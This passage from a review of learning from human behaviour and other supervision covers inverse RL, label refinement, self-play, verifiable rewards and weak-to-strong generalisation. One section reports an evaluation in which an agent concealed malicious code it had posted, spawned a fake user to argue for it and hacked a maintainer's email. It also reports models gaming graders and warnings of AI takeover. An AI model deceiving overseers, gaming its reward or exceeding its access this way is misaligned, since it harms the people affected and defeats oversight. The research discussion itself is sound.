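Another possible assumption is that people's mistakes fade as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching somebody who is still learning a task. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, and in another, the learner's behaviour converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and shows that no guarantee is possible for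 others.

Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using the connections between a person's values to interpret their behaviour. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and have misread the label. If a machine already has information that Ben hates anchovies, it can treat a mistake as more likely. Similarly, somebody who gets a flu shot probably values vaccination because they value not having flu, and a model that includes this connection can predict their attitude to other ways of avoiding flu.

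This approach could extend to events that nobody has experienced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without having seen the cousin near one. But the approach assumes that people pursue their deeper values fairly rationally, and it requires the machine to have somehow learned that Ben hates anchovies. It therefore lets the machine infer more from a few well-founded assumptions, but still depends on them.

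People disagree about how many assumptions are needed. When Armstrong presented the argument in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one commenter replied that plenty of natural assumptions are available. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can discard every explanation on which he wanted to be stabbed. A modest set of such examples might be enough to train a learner.

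Armstrong answered that any particular explanation is easy to rule out, but a great many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. In his view, adding enough examples to find the right one amounts to writing the reward function by hand. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it shows only that some assumptions are needed. Armstrong also said that he wanted to make IRL work rather than abandon it.

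*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* summarises his programme, which starts from small comparisons of the form "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It sorts these by level, since people also have preferences about their preferences, and combines them from the top level down into a single utility function. Every step is an explicit choice about whose judgements should count, and which of them.

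### Asking the person

In the earlier two-option example, a ranking of days could have corrected the bad habit, but ranking is also behaviour. If the chess player ranks her wins highest, she may want to win and be ranking honestly, or want to lose and be ranking backwards. Her policy includes her answers to any question, so the theorem covers those answers too.

Learning from rankings therefore needs its own assumption about how people express what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether designers can influence people to express preferences in the way an algorithm assumes.

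Even if the assumed model is right, comparisons are informative only about the kinds of options that people compared, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Ratings of short emails, for example, are weak evidence of what the same raters would want from a legal contract.

Asking the chess player whether she wants to win still helps, because she is much more likely to know the answer and give it truthfully than to play every move well.

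### Testing the person

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that passive records alone can't always show what a person prefers. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person, but the person prefers X in one and Y in the other. Any procedure that uses only the records has the same chance of choosing X in both worlds, and the same chance of choosing Y. These chances add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are. A reliable statement from the person, a justified limit on which worlds are possible, or an intervention could settle which option the person prefers.

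In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when an intervention helps. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Each time, the user imagines a plausible success rate for every option, given past experience, and picks the option with the highest rate. A biased user learns the same way but misperceives some results.

Suppose the options are two cafés that serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time. A biased customer perceives a good meal as good with probability 0.75 and a bad meal as good with probability 0.25. The customer's experience of the better café is then

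0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

and the same calculation gives 0.45 for the other. An unbiased customer whose cafés really do serve good meals 65% and 45% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs, would make every possible sequence of choices with the same probability. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two customers apart, even after years of lunches.

In this example the observer would misjudge the meals but still recommend the right café. The order reverses only if the customer is more likely to perceive a meal as good when it is bad than when it is good. The theorem also covers this case, but it seems much rarer.

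Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. A customer convinced that a café is excellent may dismiss a bad meal as a fluke. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by arranging a long enough run of bad meals. An unbiased customer eventually gives up on the café, while a sufficiently confident biased customer keeps going back. They also give a formula for how long a run is enough.

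The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. A customer who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one would respond to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased customer would. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains an open question.

The positive result also relies on assumptions, since the test compares two models of the customer that the observer specified beforehand. The test also deliberately gives people bad outcomes, which may be acceptable when they are ordering lunch but not when they are receiving medical treatment.

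### Looking inside the mind

Two people who behave identically may have different goals and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident.

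If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could separate her mistakes from her values. One possible program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while another would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and brains have no such labels.

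Even complete access to a machine's inner workings isn't always enough to tell what it wants. In his blog post, Armstrong describes a machine programmed only to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press another button until somebody flips the switch back. We could say that it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes. We could equally say that it wants to press the second button and the switch lets it, or that the switch changes what it wants. Nothing else inside the machine could show which description is right.

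Human brains have much more structure, including signals that register outcomes as better or worse. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes that people treat these signals as evidence about their own values. If so, a recording of the chess player's brain as she lost her queen might help show whether she had wanted to lose it. We would still have to assume that the signals track what she values and not just what feels good at the time.

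The brain may represent both how rewarding an outcome is and how much reward an action is expected to bring. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither representation fully captures a person's values.

People can also say, on reflection, which parts of their own behaviour were mistakes. These judgments are informative but unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles that has long divided opinion about what is rational. Participants disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of the questions can affect what people report about their values.

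### When there may be no right answer

The argument so far has assumed that there is a fact about what the person wants, and that the difficulty is finding it. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what the person wants "wasn't well defined". If what a person counts as their own mistakes depends on who asks and on the order of the questions, there may be several equally good ways to divide their behaviour into values and errors.

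*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* defends a middle position. It compares values to Harry Potter, who doesn't physically exist but whom people can still learn about and have beliefs about. We learn about him only through books and films, and on this view we learn about our values only through the brain's reward signals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic.

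De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes because they wrongly believe that it barely affects their health, and who would stop if they knew the truth. A machine could have all this information and still be unable to determine whether it should help them get cigarettes. That depends on whether it should serve the wants people have or the wants they would have with better information, which can't be determined from any record of their behaviour.

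One commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that when a preference is unclear, a machine should leave the person in control, even if the result is predictably worse than the best available. The machine could then use a less detailed error model, since it wouldn't need an exact account of what the smoker wants. It would still need an assumption about what counts as being in control, which is hard to specify for someone who is addicted.

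## The case for supervising with something other than demonstrations

If a record of behaviour can't show which parts were mistakes, developers can instead train the learner using people's judgments of finished work, measured outcomes such as a won game or a correct answer, or concepts that a language model has already picked up from text.

### Judging instead of doing

Judging work is often easier than producing it, so a learner can surpass the people who judge its work. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it might have taken them an hour.

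RLHF relies on people both to write examples and to compare answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, asked what happens when the supervisor is unreliable at both writing and comparing. To measure this they needed tasks with known answers, so in most of their experiments a small language model stood in for the unreliable human and supervised a larger one. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

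- On school-level maths problems, a 2-billion model supervised a 7-billion one, and a 7-billion model supervised a 70-billion one.
- On writing database queries, a 2-billion model supervised a 70-billion one.
- On following instructions while refusing unsafe ones, a 2-billion model supervised a 7-billion one.

The small model learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, then wrote demonstrations for the other half, often getting them wrong. A second version of the same small model learned to pick the better of two answers and served as the judge.

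After fine-tuning on these flawed demonstrations, the large model did better on every task than the small model that produced them, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation (see the next section). But it did much worse than the same model fine-tuned on correct answers, because it had learned to imitate some of the small model's errors.

Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the comparisons to try to remove those errors, but it added little or nothing. On the maths problems with the smaller pair of models, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

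DPO improved the model when the judge always picked the better answer, even if the demonstrations were flawed. But DPO also penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and this penalty caused trouble when the judge was unreliable. A weak penalty, which worked best with a perfect judge, let the model learn the unreliable judge's mistakes and get worse, so only a fairly strong penalty gave any gain. A strong penalty, however, also kept the model close to its starting point, including the errors it had copied from the demonstrations.

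### Repairing the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues propose using the same comparisons to correct the training examples instead of the model. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the questions in the half it did not see. On questions from its own half, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
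4. Show the judge the existing demonstration and the new answer. If the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration, but no more than 15% of the demonstrations change in a round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the updated set.

Because the last step starts from scratch, the new model can differ a lot from the previous one, and it doesn't inherit errors that the judge has removed from the data.

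According to Ye and colleagues, the data improve if the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. In a set of 100 questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct, the new answer might be correct on 50. A judge who is right 60% of the time then accepts 30 of the 50 good replacements and 20 of the 50 bad ones, for a net gain of 10 correct answers. If the new answer is correct on only 20 of the 100, the same judge accepts 12 good replacements and 32 bad ones, and the data get worse. The rule therefore holds only if the model's answers are at least about as good as the demonstrations.

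The judge is still necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking a judge, performance fell on every task.

ILR beat DPO in all four settings. On the maths problems where DPO ended at 34.1%, ILR reached 38.5% after three rounds and 37.9% after four. The gain is modest, but the judge was a 2-billion-parameter model with the same weaknesses as the demonstrator. Three versions of DPO designed to tolerate noisy comparisons ended between 33.9% and 35.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that these did poorly because they are designed for random errors, while a small model's errors tend to be systematic.

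They also ran the experiment with people, using the 70-billion-parameter model as the learner. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and others compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds. One instruction asked for an explanation of a random forest, a machine learning method. A worker had described a kind of woodland, and a judge replaced this with the model's correct explanation. In both rounds, judges preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions.

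ILR improved the model steadily over the two rounds, while DPO either improved it slowly or levelled off after a quick start. The results looked most like those from the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. People apparently judged well even with half as long to judge as to write, which is direct evidence that judging was the easier task.

The evidence comes from everyday instructions, though, and the workers lacked time rather than skill. Ye and colleagues suggest trying competition mathematics, where people would struggle for lack of skill. They also noticed that judges accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Either the answers had stopped improving, or they had become harder to judge.

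The second possibility matters most for very capable learners. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The analogy doesn't settle the matter, since a five-year-old who can't cook can still tell whether dinner tastes good. But the child can't tell whether it is nutritious, and a cook who wanted only the child's approval would choose food for its taste, even if it was unhealthy.

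Training chat assistants on people's ratings can already make their answers more convincing without making them more accurate, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### Winning the game

When a rule can measure the outcome, the learner doesn't have to persuade a judge. In the board game Go, for example, the rules determine who won, however odd the winner's moves looked.

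Early versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started by imitating 100,000 games between strong amateurs, as Quanta Magazine (2017) explains, and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version, skipped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on a system that learns to replicate it. Their program learned in a loop:

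1. A neural network looks at the board and gives each possible move a probability. It also estimates who will win.
2. A search explores about 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and produces a better set of move probabilities.
3. The program plays both sides of a game using these improved probabilities, until the rules give a winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its own move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
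5. The better network then guides the next search.

The fourth step is still imitation, but the demonstrator is the same network with time to look ahead. It usually chooses better moves than the learner, and it improves whenever the learner does, so assuming the demonstrator is better does no harm here.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Yet it was slow to learn about ladders, a capturing pattern that human players learn early.

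Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, so predicting experts more accurately did not make it the stronger player.

The 100–0 result is weaker evidence against human data because the losing program also had an older network design. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used nearly the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to a larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master could surpass humans despite its human data because it also learned from winning and losing, so the demonstrator's skill mainly limits systems that only imitate.

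### Getting the right answer

Mathematics and programming also have outcomes that a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that reasons at length before answering.

Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, skipped this step when they trained R1-Zero. They argue that a model which has to replicate human reasoning can't do better than the examples and won't explore ways of reasoning that people don't use. They rewarded R1-Zero only for reaching a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, regardless of how it reasoned.

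For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm scored each one against the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

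If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about what is correct from that question. So the model must get a question right occasionally before it can learn to get it right often. R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations of reasoning, but it could get some questions right because it started from a model that had already learned to predict a huge amount of text, much of it written by people.

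The model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although it hadn't been taught to do so with examples.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, followed by more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. If human-style examples limit a model, R1 should do worse than R1-Zero at reasoning. The results are mixed:

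| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| American maths competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1 did worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions but much better at programming. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the examples. As with AlphaGo Master, though, starting with examples clearly doesn't prevent a model from improving a great deal once it learns from outcomes. Guo and colleagues also found that rewarding the model for sticking to one language, which people prefer, made its reasoning slightly worse.

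### Outcomes that leave something out

The method needs a reward that the model can't earn by other means. Guo and colleagues refused to use a neural network to grade reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training. For writing and similar tasks, where no rule can check the answer, they went back to human-annotated examples and rewards learned from preferences. They used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, since more steps could lead the model to exploit them. (A later section explains why pushing a learned reward too far makes true performance fall.)

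Rules have gaps too. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts lists and tests it on three of them. A program that stores the three sorted lists will pass, and a model whose reward depends only on the tests gets no extra reward for writing a better one. The programmer can add more tests, but some qualities people want in software, such as being easy to maintain, are hard to test.

Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, made a much more serious version of this objection in the 2026 Hinton Lectures. He began by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and that people who wanted to stop them couldn't. He put the chance at about 50% if AI development continues as fast as possible.

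According to Field, the reason for the warning is that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and they are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. This applies to human ratings as well as automatic tests.

Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. To get past the software's maintainer, it concealed what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

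The incident shows a model pursuing an assigned result by means that nobody wanted. It doesn't show that rewards for high scores caused this, and the forecast of a takeover remains Christiano's personal judgment. But the incident does illustrate how a demonstration can convey more than a score. A person who showed how to complete the challenge without deceiving anyone would have shown that deception wasn't part of the job, while a score for completing it wouldn't convey this unless somebody thought to add a penalty for deception.

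In an interview, Christiano expected better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligent AI under control, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*.

### Using what the model already knows

A language model trained on millions of arguments about what is true, helpful or harmful may have learned these concepts well enough to apply them without further teaching. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that aims to elicit such concepts without any human labels.

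ICM takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for a way of marking them true or false that makes sense as a whole. It scores each possible labelling with

U = α · P − I

- P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each claim, the model sees all the other claims with their labels and gives a probability to this claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.
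- I counts the contradictions. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, for example.
- α sets how much P matters relative to I. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

They illustrate the idea with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. With some invented probabilities, three possible labellings would score as follows:

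| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| All true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.)

The first two labellings are exact opposites, but both are internally consistent. This is the problem from the previous section, where reversing both a person's goals and their planning left the behaviour unchanged. ICM can choose between them only because the model has learned from human writing what "harmless" usually means, and the first labelling fits that meaning better.

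The third labelling is useless but has the highest score, because a label that never changes is the easiest to predict. ICM therefore doesn't rely on the score alone. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it occasionally keeps the change anyway, which helps it recover from bad initial labels, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

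The finished labels then serve as training data for the same model. Wen and colleagues compared them with labels from other sources, using open Llama models:

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with labels from GPT-4o | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
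| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The reference labels in the first three rows are correct answers. In the last row, each label comes from one human rater, and the test compares the model with the majority view of four raters. ICM scored within about one percentage point of the result with correct labels, and higher than the result with single-rater labels.

The blog-post task matters most here because people are bad at it. Each pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman, and the bloggers had stated their own gender, so Wen and colleagues could check guesses about which was which. Five people averaged 60% on 100 test pairs, not far above chance. ICM reached about 80% without any correct labels. The model did much worse with examples labelled by people than with ICM's labels, so a human supervisor would have limited its performance. Because these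 people were judging rather than demonstrating, the result also shows that judging isn't always easy.

Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by ICM, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two did about equally well on average, though the ICM version was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. However, another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, so the result doesn't show how users would rate them.

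### Where the model's concepts run out

ICM can only find a concept that stands out in the model's existing knowledge. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined somebody who likes poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and counted that one as better. When picking the better poem, ICM did no better than guessing.

Nothing in the model could have revealed this preference, so the failure is unsurprising. But most people want some things that others don't, and a demonstration or a rating is far more informative about those things than anything the model learned from other people's writing.

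A model may also contain the right concept alongside a more prominent one. Canavan and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with several methods that use no labels, and with methods that learn from easy labelled examples and are meant to generalise to harder ones. In place of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. In earlier work, this procedure's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

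In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt described a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, because they partly tracked the character's opinion instead of the mathematics. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

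Results were worse on politicians' statements and similar political claims. When Canavan and colleagues asked which claims were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Someone who couldn't check the facts might have mistaken those labels for a fact-check.

They also tried training data in which almost all the examples were safe, as is common when looking for rare threats. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A method that had learned only from simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter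 model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

In the last test, maths problems were mixed with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods should have been confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but their confidence was about the same for both.

No method did well across these tests, and combining several methods helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests were artificial, and ICM might have done better than its stand-in. They worry most that nobody would notice such failures in practice, because people would use these methods where they can't check the answers.

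### What remains of the human standard

The person in the earlier two-option example prefers A but picks B out of habit. Each substitute for demonstrations could teach a learner to choose A if people are right about something other than how to act.

Human judges, like people who rank demonstrations, need to judge well but don't need to perform the task well themselves. Their judgments must at least be right more often than wrong.

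Training on measured outcomes doesn't require anyone to perform or judge the task well, but someone has to define the measure beforehand. The learner can pick A every day if the measure captures what makes A better, but it will pick B every day, as it did when it learned from the habit, if the measure captures something that B happens to have more of. This method therefore still depends on human ability, because the designer must know what to measure and foresee how a more capable system might satisfy the measure.

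When a model is supervised with its own concepts, its choice between A and B depends on how people in general write about them. If they usually describe A as better, the model may choose it without help. If the demonstrator has an unusual taste, such as a liking for poems about the sun, the model has no way to learn it. Human writing replaces the demonstrator's behaviour as the standard. Wen and colleagues still want people to state the principles a model should follow and to check that it has understood them as intended.

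## Whether imitators copy human mistakes or average them out

Human writing comes from millions of people, and they don't all make the same mistakes. A model that imitates them might repeat their mistakes, or the mistakes might cancel out and leave the model better than any one of them. The outcome depends mostly on whether the demonstrators go wrong in the same way.

### A vote among demonstrators

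Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse a model trained on several experts. They assume unlimited data, and that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the demonstration for any given situation. The model that fits such data best gives each action the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is also an average:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

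An average can't exceed its largest term, so a perfect copy of the group can't beat the best expert in it.

The model can beat the best expert if it favors the most probable actions over sampling in the proportions it learned. Language models have a setting for this called temperature, written τ, which usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As τ approaches zero, it almost always picks the most probable action, which amounts to a vote among the experts.

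Suppose three chess players each find the right move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise play their favourite wrong move. If each has a different favourite, an equal mixture of their moves is 40% the right move and 20% each wrong move. If all three have the same favourite, the mixture is 40% the right move and 60% the wrong one.

| Temperature | Right move, if the wrong moves differ | Right move, if the wrong move is shared |
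|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

If only two of the three share a wrong move, that move ties with the right one at 40%. A copy of one of these players would also fail at low temperature, because that player's most likely move is wrong. The improvement comes entirely from combining people whose mistakes differ.

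Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert if and only if always taking the most probable action does. They show that this works for a single expert who plays perfectly except for occasional random moves, and for a group of experts who are each perfect in one area and random in the others. Both cases assume that errors are random. With the habitual person in the earlier two-option example, a low temperature would make the cloner pick the worse option every day, just as the optimiser did. The cloner would then lose its advantage over the optimiser, which was that it did no worse than the person.

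### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of games from the chess website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300, and a third on players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

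At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage of the paper puts the 1000 model closer to 1450. The 1500 model did not exceed the ratings in its training data.

For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

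Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated chess player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. As evidence, they found that in positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied less in the data from stronger players.

That evidence is weak, because moves vary little whether players all make the same mistake or all find the right move. Another explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond a rating of 1500 whatever it learns from. Training the same model on games by players rated up to 2000 would help decide between the two explanations.

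Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't. A vote among demonstrators can remove blunders, but it can only select a move that they already play fairly often.

### When a vote isn't enough

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of voting "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can surpass its demonstrators. It tests all three with simulated experts who write sentences about fictional people and places, so the models can't already know the facts.

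In the denoising test, each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote can fail. Skill selection can still work if people write more about the subjects they understand. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each averages 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor 80% of the text about medicine, a model that copies them faithfully is right

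0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the time on both subjects, even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumed that every expert comments equally often on everything. If the lawyer and the doctor did that, the model would fall back to 60%.

An imitator can learn the truth even when most people believe a misconception, if the people who know better write more about it. Imagine that 950 out of 1,000 people believe a myth about a disease, and the other 50 are specialists who know better. If everyone writes one page about it, 950 pages will repeat the myth and 50 will be accurate. But if each specialist writes 40 pages, the accurate pages will outnumber the false ones by 2,000 to 950. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly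 kept to their own subjects.

The third way, skill generalisation, combines facts when no single expert knows them all. One expert might know where a woman was born, and another might know who the mayor of that town is. A model that has learned from both could name the mayor of her birthplace. This was much harder, and the model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. When the model first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out this step turns the problem back into one of selection, since each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows.

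### Stronger students of weaker supervisors

Voting and selection both draw on many demonstrators. A learner can also surpass a single supervisor if it already knows more than the supervisor does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as a model of people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels produced by much smaller models, and measured how much of the performance gap the student recovered:

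(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered between almost none of it and more than 40%. When predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. This last task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

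Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions when they conflict with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to Burns and colleagues, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 then came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. (All of these models are now several generations old.)

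The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if they shared some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller students. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors.

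In further tests, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed only where they fell. Students could learn to ignore random errors and end up far more accurate than their labels, but they quickly picked up the pattern when the errors fell on the longest questions. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, so the student could copy it just by reading. Recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to about 5% with the extra confidence term.

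Language models learn by predicting what people write, so human errors may be among the easiest for them to copy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic, because their students had not practiced predicting the smaller models that supervised them.

### Which errors a student absorbs

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) works out the answer exactly for simpler learners. It finds that a student inherits its teacher's errors one for one in whatever it learns from the teacher, and filters out the teacher's noise elsewhere. A student that has to agree with its teacher must also discard useful information that the teacher ignores, which limits how well it can do.

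This means that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher, as Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show. In the main case they study, the student's error is

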